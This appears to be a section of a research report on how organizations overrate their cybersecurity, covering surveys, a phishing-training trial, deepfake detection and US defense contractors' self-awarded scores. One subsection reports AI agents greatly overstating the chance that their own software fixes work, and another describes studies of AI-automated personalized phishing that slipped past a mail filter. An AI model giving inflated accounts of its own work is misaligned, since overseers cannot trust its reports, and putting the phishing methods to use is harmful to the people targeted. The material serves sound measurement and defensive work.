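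These objections weaken the evidence for overly narrow ranges the least. The executives answered the same straightforward question every quarter, and no floor at 50% pushed their answers upward. Random error also can't easily explain a large gap between average confidence and average accuracy, except near the ends of the scale. In this report's first table, the security team's confidence averaged 82%, while its defenses held 69.5% of the time. Errors that were equally likely to be too high or too low would have roughly canceled out.

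The evidence that unskilled people are more overconfident than skilled people is weaker. When researchers sort people by test score, the lowest-scoring group includes some who were merely unlucky and so look overconfident. The same sorting makes the top group look too modest.

### Employees and security managers

This problem affects some security research. Ament (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Security Expert*, surveyed 239 people and found that those who knew little about information security typically overrated their performance, while those who knew a lot often underrated it. The finding may be true, but random error would produce the same pattern.

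A much larger study has a similar weakness. Frank, Wacker and Ranft, in *Same or Not the Same?* (2024), gave a 20-question security quiz to employees of an international pharmaceutical company and analyzed 2,867 responses. Employees estimated their scores and their rank among colleagues. About 52% overestimated their scores, expecting 15.3 right answers on average but getting 11.6. About 48% ranked themselves too high, placing themselves around 29th out of 100 when they were around 58th.

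Those gaps describe only the employees whose guesses were too high. Even if guesses were unbiased but inaccurate, roughly half would be too high, so the 52% is weak evidence that the workforce as a whole was overconfident. It does show that many employees judged their own knowledge badly. A quiz also measures only what people know, and an employee who can define phishing may still click on a phishing link.

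Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012), in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, surveyed executives in charge of information systems and found that they considered their own firms less vulnerable than others. The difference was larger when they compared their firm with a distant one that shared little information with it. Executives who felt more in control of the threats also tended to be more optimistic.

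The researchers had explained why they used this method in an earlier study of computer users, *I Am Fine but You Are Not* (2005). Many security losses go undiscovered or unreported, so nobody knows a firm's true risk. Researchers can still test whether people rate themselves as safer than others, and they assume that most people can't be safer than average.

That assumption can be wrong. Suppose nine firms each have a 5% chance of a serious breach this year and a tenth has a 55% chance. The average is 10%, so nine of the ten firms are right to think they are safer than average. The survey of executives also did not test any firm's defenses. The effect of distance is more informative, because a firm's own security is the same whichever firm an executive compares it with. This effect suggests that executives assume the worst about firms they know little about.

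A better test compares what people believe about their security with what an inspection finds. The 2005 paper describes a survey in which AOL and the National Cyber Security Alliance interviewed 329 computer users and then had technicians scan their machines. The users underestimated how much malicious software they had and overestimated how often they updated their virus protection. However, the survey is more than twenty years old, and its respondents were adults answering for their own computers, not for organizations.

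Software developers may make the same comparison about their code. *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* (Ivory, 2022) describes a study in which professional developers and computer science students rated how susceptible they and the "average developer" were to common security flaws. Ivory described the analysis as still in progress. The design has the same limit as the survey of executives, since a developer who claims to write safer code than average may be right, and only a test of the code could show whether that is so.

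MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Case for Lean Cybersecurity Leadership* reports a study of 34 executives responsible for cyber risk. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts work toward agreement, usually over several rounds of questions. The executives rated how well their own organizations and their peers could handle eight kinds of attack, including ransomware and phishing. They rated their own organizations higher, and the gap was larger for the more damaging attacks.

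The sample of 34 people is small, and a method designed to produce agreement may exaggerate how widely they share a view. The researchers also did not measure the organizations' defenses. The article concludes that adding senior security staff can increase overconfidence, but the study did not compare organizations before and after they added such staff.

The interviews also cast doubt on whether the executives believed their own ratings. Some said they felt pressure to reassure their boards, and one said, "You need to project confidence." An executive who says this may privately have an accurate view of the defenses.

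### From individuals to organizations

An organization's estimate usually passes through several people, which may or may not improve it. Averaging several estimates removes some random error but leaves any error that everyone shares. Suppose ten managers all overrate a filter by 15 points because they read the same sales material, and each also makes a personal error of about 10 points. If the personal errors are independent, averaging shrinks them to about 3 points, but the shared 15-point error remains. The managers will also agree more closely than their evidence justifies, and they may take that agreement as a sign that they are right.

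Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers who take large risks tend to be either promoted or fired, so many who reach the top are overconfident. They also found that companies whose finance chiefs gave narrow ranges invested more and carried more debt, and that investment rose after such a finance chief arrived. This is some evidence that one executive's overconfidence can affect a whole company. But a company that plans to expand may also prefer to hire a confident finance chief, and the researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

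Direct evidence about organizations is scarce. *Perception deception* is a case study of one financial institution. The researcher interviewed 24 employees, from tellers to executives, read internal policies and examiners' reports, and observed the premises during and after working hours. The executives were too optimistic about the institution's security, and their optimism influenced which security measures got priority. This evidence is more direct than any of the surveys, because the researcher could compare executives' beliefs with what was happening in the building. But the study covers only one institution, and the comparison depended on the researcher's judgment.

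In *Persistent Cybersecurity Overconfidence*, Smith, Ganye and colleagues (2026) present the design of an experiment that may help explain how such beliefs last. Participants will act as an organization's decision-makers for 12 rounds, judging its defenses and dividing a fixed budget. The researchers will know the true risk in each round, so they can measure overconfidence directly. They expect unclear feedback to strengthen the effects of overconfidence and near misses to reinforce overconfidence itself, but they have not yet reported results. Participants will also play their roles alone, without colleagues to challenge them or a board to satisfy.

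For now, the experiments on individuals give good reason to distrust an organization's narrow ranges and untested confidence, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the error in a particular organization.

### AI agents judging their own work

Organizations increasingly give security work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent might repair a flaw in a bank's payment software and then report that the repair works. The bank needs to know how reliable that report is.

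*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. Agents built on three models tried to solve each problem. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could read the code but not change it or see the results of the tests that decided success.

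| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The tasks were hard, so critics of the hard-easy effect would expect some apparent overconfidence. But random error can't explain gaps this large. An agent that guessed at random between 0 and 100% would average 50%, which is closer to the truth than any of the three agents came.

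The reviewers were also poor at telling good solutions from bad ones. Given one successful and one failed solution, a useful reviewer should usually be more confident in the successful one. Gemini's reviewer would rank such a pair correctly 51% of the time, Claude's 55% and GPT's 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the bank wanted to recheck only the doubtful repairs, these estimates would hardly help it find them.

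Seeing more of the work did not reliably improve the agents' predictions of their own success. Before starting, Gemini predicted a 99% chance of success on average. When asked during the work, agents usually became less confident over time, but by about the same amount whether they later succeeded or failed. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average prediction was 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%, so agents can also be underconfident, at least partway through a task.

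The sample is small, with 22 successes for Gemini, and all the tasks involved general software problems. None tested whether an agent can judge a mail filter or a network's defenses. Newer models have also replaced these three. If a newer model solves more problems and its confidence stays the same, the gap will shrink even though the model is no better at judging itself.

Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond this experiment. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting agents to state their confidence, and in all three the stated confidence consistently exceeded the agents' success rate. The estimates were useful for ranking the tasks but not as probabilities. The evidence on language models in general is mixed, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. A company would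 therefore have to check its own agent on tasks like those it plans to assign.

If the company asks a different developer's model for a second opinion, that opinion may also be overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT's and Gemini's reviewers both overrated each other's solutions in a test on 25 tasks. GPT's reviewer gave Gemini's solutions an average confidence of 51%, compared with 74% for its own model's. Gemini's reviewer gave GPT's solutions 91%, compared with 72% for its own model's. Telling the reviewer to search for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it (see the later section on corrections). A bank that relies on an agent's report should therefore run its own tests on the repaired software before using it for payments.

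## Surveys of confidence and simulated attacks on staff

Most figures on how organizations rate their defenses against AI-enabled threats come from surveys, and companies that sell security products paid for many of those surveys. The results differ widely. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals, 46% said their organizations were not adequately prepared for AI-driven threats, compared with 45% in 2025 and 60% in 2024. But in IRONSCALES's *Beyond Detection* (2025), 99% of 500 American IT and security professionals said they were confident in their organizations' defenses against deepfakes, and 73% were "very confident".

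### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the difference comes from the questions. A manager who thinks a defense will probably work might say she is "somewhat confident" in it and also say her company is "not adequately prepared". The 99% apparently includes every degree of confidence. Deloitte's *Future of Cyber Survey* likewise found that 85% of respondents were somewhat or very confident in their organizations' cybersecurity strategy, but someone can be confident in a strategy without expecting it to stop a particular attack.

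The same respondents can appear more or less confident depending on the question. PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights* asked 1,971 security and operations executives how well their organizations could withstand a major attack on various weak points, such as unpatched software. About half said "very capable" for individual weak points, but only 6% said so for every one on the list. The 6% figure is more relevant because an attacker can choose which weak point to target.

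The results also depend on who is surveyed. In Darktrace's survey, 77% of respondents in Japan called their organizations unprepared, compared with 21% in Brazil. Japanese companies may have weaker defenses, or Japanese respondents may be more modest. Either way, if Brazilians replaced Japanese respondents in a tenth of the sample, the overall figure would fall by 5.6 points. A change in the mix of countries could therefore explain some of the fall from 60% to 45%. Chance could not explain a fall that large if each year's sample was about 1,500, because the difference between two years would have a standard error of 1.8 points. The later rise from 45% to 46% is well within that error.

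IRONSCALES surveyed only Americans, which may have raised its figure. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), US respondents were the most confident in a 2026 six-country survey by the security company Bitdefender, although they also reported more AI-driven attacks.

The sponsors' effect on the results is less clear, because a security vendor can use either low or high confidence to promote its products. Darktrace sells AI-based defenses, and a company that feels unprepared may want to buy some. IRONSCALES sells email security, and it presents the high confidence in its survey as a dangerous mistake that better tools and training can fix. Sponsors may have more influence over which questions to include and which answers to publish, but this is conjecture.

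### Leaders and practitioners

Several surveys found that senior people were more confident than their staff. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 50% of security leaders said their organizations had a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Both groups answered the same question, and Bromiley calls the gap "a real perception difference". The SANS Institute, which ran the survey, sells security training, and a security company sponsored the report.

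The evidence for that is weak because only 57 leaders took part, compared with 536 practitioners. The standard error is 6.6 points for the leaders and 2.1 for the practitioners, so the standard error of the difference is √(6.6² + 2.1²), or about 6.9 points. The 14-point gap is therefore about two standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 28 points. Bromiley describes this gap as the sharpest in the data, and the largest of several noisy gaps tends to be larger than the true difference.

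The leaders were also a separate group, and Bromiley doesn't say that they worked for the same organizations as the practitioners. If more of the leaders worked for large companies, more of them may really have had formal programs. To show a difference in perception, SANS would have to ask leaders and practitioners at the same companies. Bromiley adds that some leaders claimed to have a formal program while still in the early stages of writing policy. But 50% gave the first answer and 44% gave the second, which adds up to 94%, so the published figures don't show that any leader gave both.

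Bitdefender's *Cybersecurity Assessment Report* (2025) found a larger gap. Bitdefender asked 1,200 IT and security professionals how confident they were in their organization's ability to manage risk "as the attack surface continues to grow". The question did not mention AI. Among top executives such as chief information security officers, 45% were "very confident", compared with 19% of mid-level managers. The report doesn't give the number of people at each rank, but even with only 100 in each group, a 26-point gap would be about four standard errors.

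Executives may also tend to choose stronger answers in surveys. In the same survey, 57% of them strongly agreed that their organization's shortage of security skills had worsened, compared with 40% of mid-level managers. They were also more likely to say that someone had told them to keep a breach quiet (69% against 46%). These answers make it hard to argue that executives were confident because nobody had told them about the problems.

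A year later, Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026) reported that 57.8% of about 600 managers, but only 45.9% of about 600 practitioners, thought their organization could see all of its employees' use of AI tools. With samples this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In Bitdefender's own commentary, *2026 Cybersecurity Assessment*, Sussman (2026) suggests that leaders may be underestimating unapproved AI use. That is plausible, but practitioners may also not know about all of their company's monitoring. Comparing network records with the tools each group knew about would help settle the question.

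The World Economic Forum's *Preparedness paradox* describes a poll of 500 chief executives and chief information security officers in the United States and the United Kingdom, commissioned by the insurer AXIS. Among the security officers, 19.5% were confident that AI would strengthen their cyber defenses, compared with 29.7% of the chief executives. Only 44% of the British respondents said their organizations could defend themselves against AI-driven threats. Respondents nevertheless expressed confidence in how they compared with their peers, which could be overplacement or correct.

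These gaps show at most that one group is wrong, and it could be the practitioners. They spend their days dealing with alerts and unpatched machines, so they may give too little weight to defenses that work unnoticed. Deciding which group is right requires an outside measurement, like the inspections of contractors' security scores in the next section.

### Confidence beside test scores

IRONSCALES reported performance as well as confidence. While 99% were confident, organizations' average first-try pass rate was 44% in deepfake simulations, which test whether staff fall for fabricated media. About 74% of organizations had pass rates below 60%, and only 8.4% reached 80% or more.

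The same people appear to have supplied both figures. The only source IRONSCALES describes is its survey of 500 professionals, so respondents probably reported their own organizations' pass rates. This avoids comparing different companies, but it means nobody outside those companies measured the results. IRONSCALES also doesn't explain what counted as a pass or how hard the simulations were. Its broad definition of a deepfake includes doctored emails and altered documents.

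Of the respondents, 73% were very confident and 74% reported pass rates below 60%. If all the respondents answered both questions, at least 47% were very confident despite reporting such low pass rates, because the two shares add up to 147%. These people knew the scores they reported, but they may have thought that other defenses would stop a fraud after an employee was fooled. A bank where most staff fail to recognize a cloned voice can still be safe if two people must approve every large payment.

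The reported losses are harder to explain in that way. About 55% of respondents said their organizations had lost money to deepfake or AI-voice fraud in the past year, so at least 54% were both confident and had lost money. Among the organizations with losses, the average was more than $280,000. Even so, a company may have stopped most of the frauds attempted against it, or fixed the weakness after losing money. IRONSCALES did not ask respondents to predict a pass rate or a loss before they knew the result, so the survey doesn't meet the standard for evidence of overrating set at the start of this report. IRONSCALES also sells protection against deepfakes, and its report ends by inviting readers to contact the company for help with their defenses.

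A company could run a better version of this test cheaply by asking its managers, before the next simulation, to write down the share of staff they expect to pass, and then comparing their answers with the result.

### A randomized trial of phishing training

Many organizations rely on training to stop phishing. In the SANS survey, 45% of practitioners put user awareness training among the three most effective defenses against AI threats. Only software that looks for unusual behavior ranked higher. In the IRONSCALES survey, 88% of organizations had trained staff on deepfakes.

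*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of phishing training on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. Each month, the health system sent every employee one of ten simulated phishing emails and recorded who clicked the link.

The health system randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Employees in four of the groups saw training material as soon as they clicked. The material was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just received. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error page.

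On average across the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 points before rounding. After adjusting for factors such as the email and the month, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14%), so the benefit was probably real but small.

Training makes even less difference to an attacker who needs only one person to click. If 20 people in a department receive such an email and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 95% at the control group's rate and 92% at the trained groups' rate.

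The choice of email mattered far more than the training, as five of the ten show:

| Subject of the email | Control group clicked | Trained groups clicked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Docusign document | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

This variation can make training look effective when it isn't. If a company sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December, and trained everyone in between, its click rate would fall from about 31% to 2%, and the security team could in good faith credit the training. But the untrained control group's click rates for the same two emails fell just as far. To measure the effect of training, a company needs an untrained group that receives the same emails, and Ho and colleagues note that few have one.

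A low click rate in one month was also falsely reassuring. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked on at least one. Hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

The benefit was small partly because only people who clicked saw the training, so most employees received none in a given month. Those who did see it rarely paid attention. More than half of training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. In earlier laboratory studies with better results, volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, and in one study they spent 15 minutes.

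Employees who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who saw one but did not finish. More careful people may also be more likely to finish, though, so the exercise may not have caused the difference. Ho and colleagues think it caused at least some of it, because people who finished reading pages showed no such improvement. Those who completed several reading pages did worse, but only people who keep clicking can complete several.

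The health system also required a separate security course every year. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long ago. This evidence is weaker because everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

The trial has other limits. It covered one organization, and a click doesn't always lead to a stolen password. The error page may have taught some of the control group that something was wrong, which would make the training look less effective. Ho and colleagues also did not measure whether trained staff reported suspicious emails sooner, which could help a security team block an attack. But other randomized trials have had similar results, including one they cite with 14,000 employees over 15 months that found no benefit and some signs of harm.

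Other kinds of training might work better. Steven Furnell, an expert quoted by IEEE (2025), a professional association for engineers, said that success depends on the form of training and the effort put into it. Ho and colleagues could not rule out benefits from very different methods, such as live instruction. But they suggest spending limited money instead on technical measures that still work when an employee is fooled by an email, such as physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

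The trial did not record how much the health system's managers expected the training to help, so it doesn't show that they overrated it. But other organizations can use its result as a base rate. A security team that expects similar training to halve its click rate should have a good reason to expect a much larger effect than the trial found.

### Phishing emails written by AI

Each email in that trial went unchanged to thousands of people. AI makes it easy to tailor each email to its reader, so it matters how much tailoring raises the click rate.

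Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested four kinds of email on 101 participants. Personalized emails written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click, as did emails by human experts. Control emails got 12% to click. Each group had about 25 people, which is enough to give good evidence that the AI emails beat the control emails. But the difference between the AI and expert click rates has a standard error of about 14 points, so the study can't show that the two are equally effective.

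*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on about 7,700 university email addresses. A program searched the web for each address, profiled the person and wrote them an email, for about 3 cents per person. About 10% of recipients clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails written by either a person or an AI. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each email, 24 of 99 recipients clicked.

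The comparison with generic emails probably overstates the benefit of personalization. The personalized emails went to people with information online, while most of the generic ones seem to have gone to people without any. Among people with information online, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the group. Personalization made little difference for those with the most information online, of whom 6.3% clicked on personalized emails and about 5.5% on generic ones.

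Even so, a university that tested its staff only with generic emails would underestimate the danger from personalized ones, especially those written by a skilled human attacker. The 10% may also be too low for an AI attacker, because Czybik and colleagues used only models that an attacker could run privately, did not try to find the best ones, and had warned staff about phishing no more than a few weeks earlier.

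The researchers had set the university's mail filter to let their emails through during the experiment. When they tested the filter against the attacks, it flagged only 1 of 3,949. A filter's record against ordinary spam would have been a poor guide to that result. As with the training trial, nobody recorded how well the university had expected the filter to perform.

Heiding and colleagues found that AI can also help defenders. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sort 381 emails, and it was right 97.25% of the time without flagging any legitimate email as phishing. That result doesn't show how the model would have done on the 3,948 emails that the filter missed, or against an attacker who rewrites each email until the model classifies it as legitimate. A company could find out by running the filter and the model on the same new emails.

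### How well people judge deepfakes

Deepfake experiments can compare confidence with accuracy more directly, because researchers know which videos are fake. People often detect deepfakes only slightly better than chance. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites an earlier study of political deepfakes in which this was true even when participants received warnings or rewards.

Participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) judged videos from two collections, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy on both. More confident participants did better on one collection but not on the other. Participants rated their confidence only once per collection, after two rounds of judgments with feedback in between, so the study could not show whether they became more cautious after learning of their mistakes.

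*What I See is What I Hear* (2026) asked hearing, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants to rate their confidence on each video. Hearing participants were underconfident when they felt unsure and well calibrated when they felt sure, while the deaf and hard-of-hearing groups were moderately overconfident. These results depend partly on how the researchers converted a five-point scale into probabilities. They treated the lowest rating as 50% and the highest as 100%, though someone who chose the highest may have meant only 90%.

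Earlier research is also mixed. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that people tend to be overconfident about deepfakes, but that some studies found confident people to be somewhat more accurate. The experiments on employees' self-assessment had similarly mixed results.

The main concern for a company is whether a confident employee will skip a check, such as calling a colleague back on a known number before paying an invoice. *Fooling the Mind Twice* suggests that people who overrate their ability may be less willing to look for other evidence, but the researchers did not measure this. If a company requires the call for every large payment, however genuine the request seems, the check does not depend on how confident the employee is.

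## Self-awarded security scores checked by outsiders

The US military provides the best-documented cases of outsiders checking how organizations rate their own security. These outsiders have included testers, consultants and prosecutors. They checked computer security in general, and none measured defenses against AI-enabled attacks.

### Weapon systems from 2012 to 2017

The US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* reviewed tests that the military ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons still under development. Nearly all the major programs tested had weaknesses that an attacker could use to disrupt a mission.

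The testers rarely needed advanced methods. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up default passwords on the internet, which worked because nobody had changed them. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators often failed to notice the teams' intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators didn't suspect one because the system often crashed anyway. On a third system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so people had learned to ignore it.

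Many weapons program officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a security test. They pointed to their security controls, such as firewalls and limits on what each user could do. But a control can exist and still fail, as in one system that limited users according to their roles but did not encrypt its internal traffic, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

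Other officials had seen test results and discounted them as unrealistic, saying the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. That is a fair point about how easily an outsider could get in, but other conditions made the tests milder than a real attack. Some networks were off limits. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, while an enemy could spend months or years. The objection also doesn't explain why known flaws had not been fixed. One program had fixed only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again.

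GAO interviewed only nine program offices and did not choose them at random. For security reasons it did not name the offices or the tests, so readers can't compare an official's confidence with the test result for the same weapon. The military may also have fixed some of the flaws before putting the weapons into service. Even so, nearly every tested system had serious weaknesses, so an official in charge of an untested one should expect it to have some too.

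### How contractors score themselves

In later reviews, GAO examined how the Pentagon checks its contractors. About 200,000 companies supply the US military, and those that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. Since late 2020, they have also had to post a score in a Pentagon database. Each company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how serious the gap could be. A company that met none would score −203.

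The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently meet cybersecurity requirements. In response, the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, under which accredited outside assessors would check many of the companies every three years. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the Pentagon's plans for the program covered six of the seven elements of a full strategy. The main gap was that the Pentagon had not documented what it would do if there were too few assessors.

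GAO was reviewing the Pentagon's preparations, not the accuracy of contractors' scores, and the inspector general's report came out before contractors had to post scores. So neither shows how far a typical contractor's score is from the one an outsider would give.

### The MORSE case

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that had contracts with the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, six points below the maximum. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired that year told the company that its score was −142 and that it had implemented about 22% of the requirements.

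According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with MORSE, the company left its score of 104 in the database until June 2023, nearly eleven months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government served a subpoena. MORSE then posted a score of 57, and by May 2024 it had reached 110.

In 2025 MORSE agreed to pay $4.6 million and accepted responsibility for these facts, but did not admit fraud. The government contends that MORSE's claims for payment were false or fraudulent, and the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* alleges that MORSE knew it had not complied.

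MORSE's original score of 104 could have been an honest mistake, though the 246-point gap between it and the consultant's score would be very large for one. Someone at MORSE may have counted half-finished measures as complete, while the consultant grouped partly implemented requirements with missing ones. Of the 72 repair plans the consultant proposed, 28 covered only documentation, so some measures may have been working without the required paperwork. The consultant's score also came 18 months after MORSE's own, and a consultant who might sell repairs has a reason to be strict. However, MORSE admits that throughout this period it lacked some controls whose absence could lead to serious intrusions.

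An honest mistake is much harder to believe after July 2022, because the company had the consultant's score and kept the old one on file. MORSE may have disputed the new score or wanted to fix the problems first, but the Pentagon still saw 104. The settlement doesn't show what anyone believed, because under the False Claims Act, the law the government used, a company acts "knowingly" even if it only shows reckless disregard for the truth.

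People inside MORSE may also have disagreed. The whistleblower who sued the company in January 2023 was its head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The law also gave him a financial reason to sue, since his share of the settlement was 18.5%, or about $850,000.

MORSE is a poor guide to the typical contractor, because such cases come to light when someone thinks the gap is large enough to sue over. Suppose 1,000 contractors score themselves without bias, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 points. The ten who overrate themselves most will be too high by more than 100 points on average. Prosecutors who hear only about those ten could conclude that contractors vastly overrate themselves, even though the industry's scores are right on average.

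### Higher scores and lower confidence

Surveys cover more companies, though they rely on what contractors say. In May 2026 Merrill Research surveyed 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to such companies. The average self-awarded score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). But only 65% of respondents were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024.

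Chance is unlikely to explain the latest fall, which was 24 points. If each survey had about 300 respondents, the difference between two years would have a standard error of about 3 points. A change in the kinds of companies that responded could explain part of the fall.

The prospect of outside checks may have made contractors more candid. Mandatory outside assessments were due to start on November 10, 2026, six months after the survey, and people who expect someone to check their work may look harder for mistakes. Greater candor should have lowered scores, but the average rose by 18 points. Companies could have improved their security while also scoring themselves more strictly. For example, a 30-point gain from better security and a 12-point drop from stricter scoring would produce the same 18-point rise.

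A less flattering explanation fits equally well. Since November 2025, the Pentagon has required companies to complete a self-assessment to win some contracts. Some companies may have raised their scores to qualify, then admitted their doubts in a survey, where doing so carried no penalty. Outside scores for the same companies in both years would show which explanation is right. Without them, the fall in confidence is not evidence that contractors now judge their own security more accurately.

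Many contractors also probably call themselves compliant while some requirements are still unmet. In 2025, 69% said, based on their own assessments, that they complied with the Pentagon's security rules, but the average score was 33, according to CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready* (2025). If all of those companies had scored a perfect 110, the rest would have had to average about −138, close to the score the consultant gave MORSE.

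A later survey of 273 organizations, Kiteworks' *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB*, seems to contradict the fall in confidence. In it, 96% were confident that their score would hold up under review. The 96% may include people who were only somewhat confident, while the 65% excludes them. Kiteworks, a software vendor, also describes its respondents as already qualified and engaged.

Kiteworks (2026) compares the 96% with the 29% who could show both a current score submission and an independently audited platform, and treats the difference as unfounded confidence. But a company can score itself correctly without an audited platform, so the difference doesn't measure errors in self-scoring.

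### The suspension of outside assessments

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the mandatory outside assessments before they had begun. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the government will carry out "select" assessments of its own, according to *About CMMC* from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself). The memo announcing the decision cited high costs and a severe shortage of assessors, as quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. GAO had warned of a possible shortage four months earlier.

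Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that the program should focus less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Her criticism is reasonable, because at the 4.7-month doubling time mentioned earlier, the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete would grow about 200-fold over the three years between assessments. But a contractor's self-assessment also describes a single point in time and lasts three years, with only a yearly statement that the company still complies.

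Contractors still have reason to fear prosecution. Lawyers writing in Byte Back (2026) warned that self-awarded scores could become "Exhibit A" in False Claims Act investigations, and 84% of the organizations in the Kiteworks survey were worried about their legal exposure. That fear should discourage scores that a company knows to be false or has reason to doubt, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a company that believes its score sees no reason to change it. An outside assessor can catch both kinds of inaccurate score.

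The suspension has already changed which contracts companies bid for. In the same survey, 55% said they were now bidding on work they would previously have avoided because of the certification requirements, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*. Some of these companies may be secure but could not afford an assessment, while others may have doubted they would pass.

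The Pentagon has also put off a chance to learn how accurate the scores are, since each outside assessment would have produced a second score to compare with the company's own. It could still find out by assessing a random sample of contractors itself. Choosing contractors because they look suspicious would bring back the problem with the MORSE case. If the gaps between the two scores had a standard deviation of 60 points, assessing 200 contractors would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 8 points. The Pentagon has estimated that an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, so 200 would cost less than $24 million even at the highest figure.

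### Small organizations in Iceland

Many organizations outside the defense industry have no external check on their security. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (Cicenaitė, Welsh and Neukirchen, 2026) reports a survey of 130 organizations, most of them small, with a response rate of 19%. For each of seven kinds of attack, between 58% and 71% of respondents felt adequately protected to at least some extent. Yet 37% said their organizations had never had a security audit, and 23% had experienced a security incident in the past year.

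Cicenaitė and colleagues conclude that many of the organizations have a false sense of security and that the incidents contradict their feeling of protection, but the published figures don't establish this. Even for ransomware, where the share that felt protected was highest, 71% felt protected and 23% had an incident. These add up to less than 100%, so the organizations that felt protected may have had no incidents. The researchers have not yet tested whether confidence was related to incidents. Many respondents also chose "to some extent", a modest claim that is compatible with an occasional incident.

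The audit figure is more troubling because managers of an organization that has never had an audit have little basis for knowing whether it is well protected. The weapons officials with untested systems were in the same position.

### Compliance and protection

Even a company with an accurate score of 110 might not withstand an attack, because assessors check whether the required measures are in place without testing whether an attacker could get past them, as a red team would. Some of the officials GAO interviewed in 2018 said the results of simulated attacks were a better sign of security than compliance documents.

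The score also adds up points, while an attacker needs only one gap. A company that lacks one five-point measure scores 105, and one that lacks twenty one-point measures scores 90, but the first company may be easier to break into. The score can also understate a company's security, because a company can lose points for missing paperwork that would make no difference to an attacker. Outside audits of AI developers, covered in the next section, can likewise confirm that a company follows its procedures without showing that its safeguards work.

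Software can multiply a mistake in a self-assessment. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes compliance tools that copy one answer to related questions under other sets of rules, so a single wrong answer could support about ten claims of compliance. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

The defense cases are most relevant to automated hacking. The weapons testers got in using default passwords, free software and flaws that program staff already knew about. AI agents have since completed much harder intrusions on simulated networks, so more attackers can now exploit basic weaknesses like these. An organization that overrates its basic controls probably also overrates its resistance to automated hacking. The size of that error is unknown because the tests are old and used human testers rather than AI agents.

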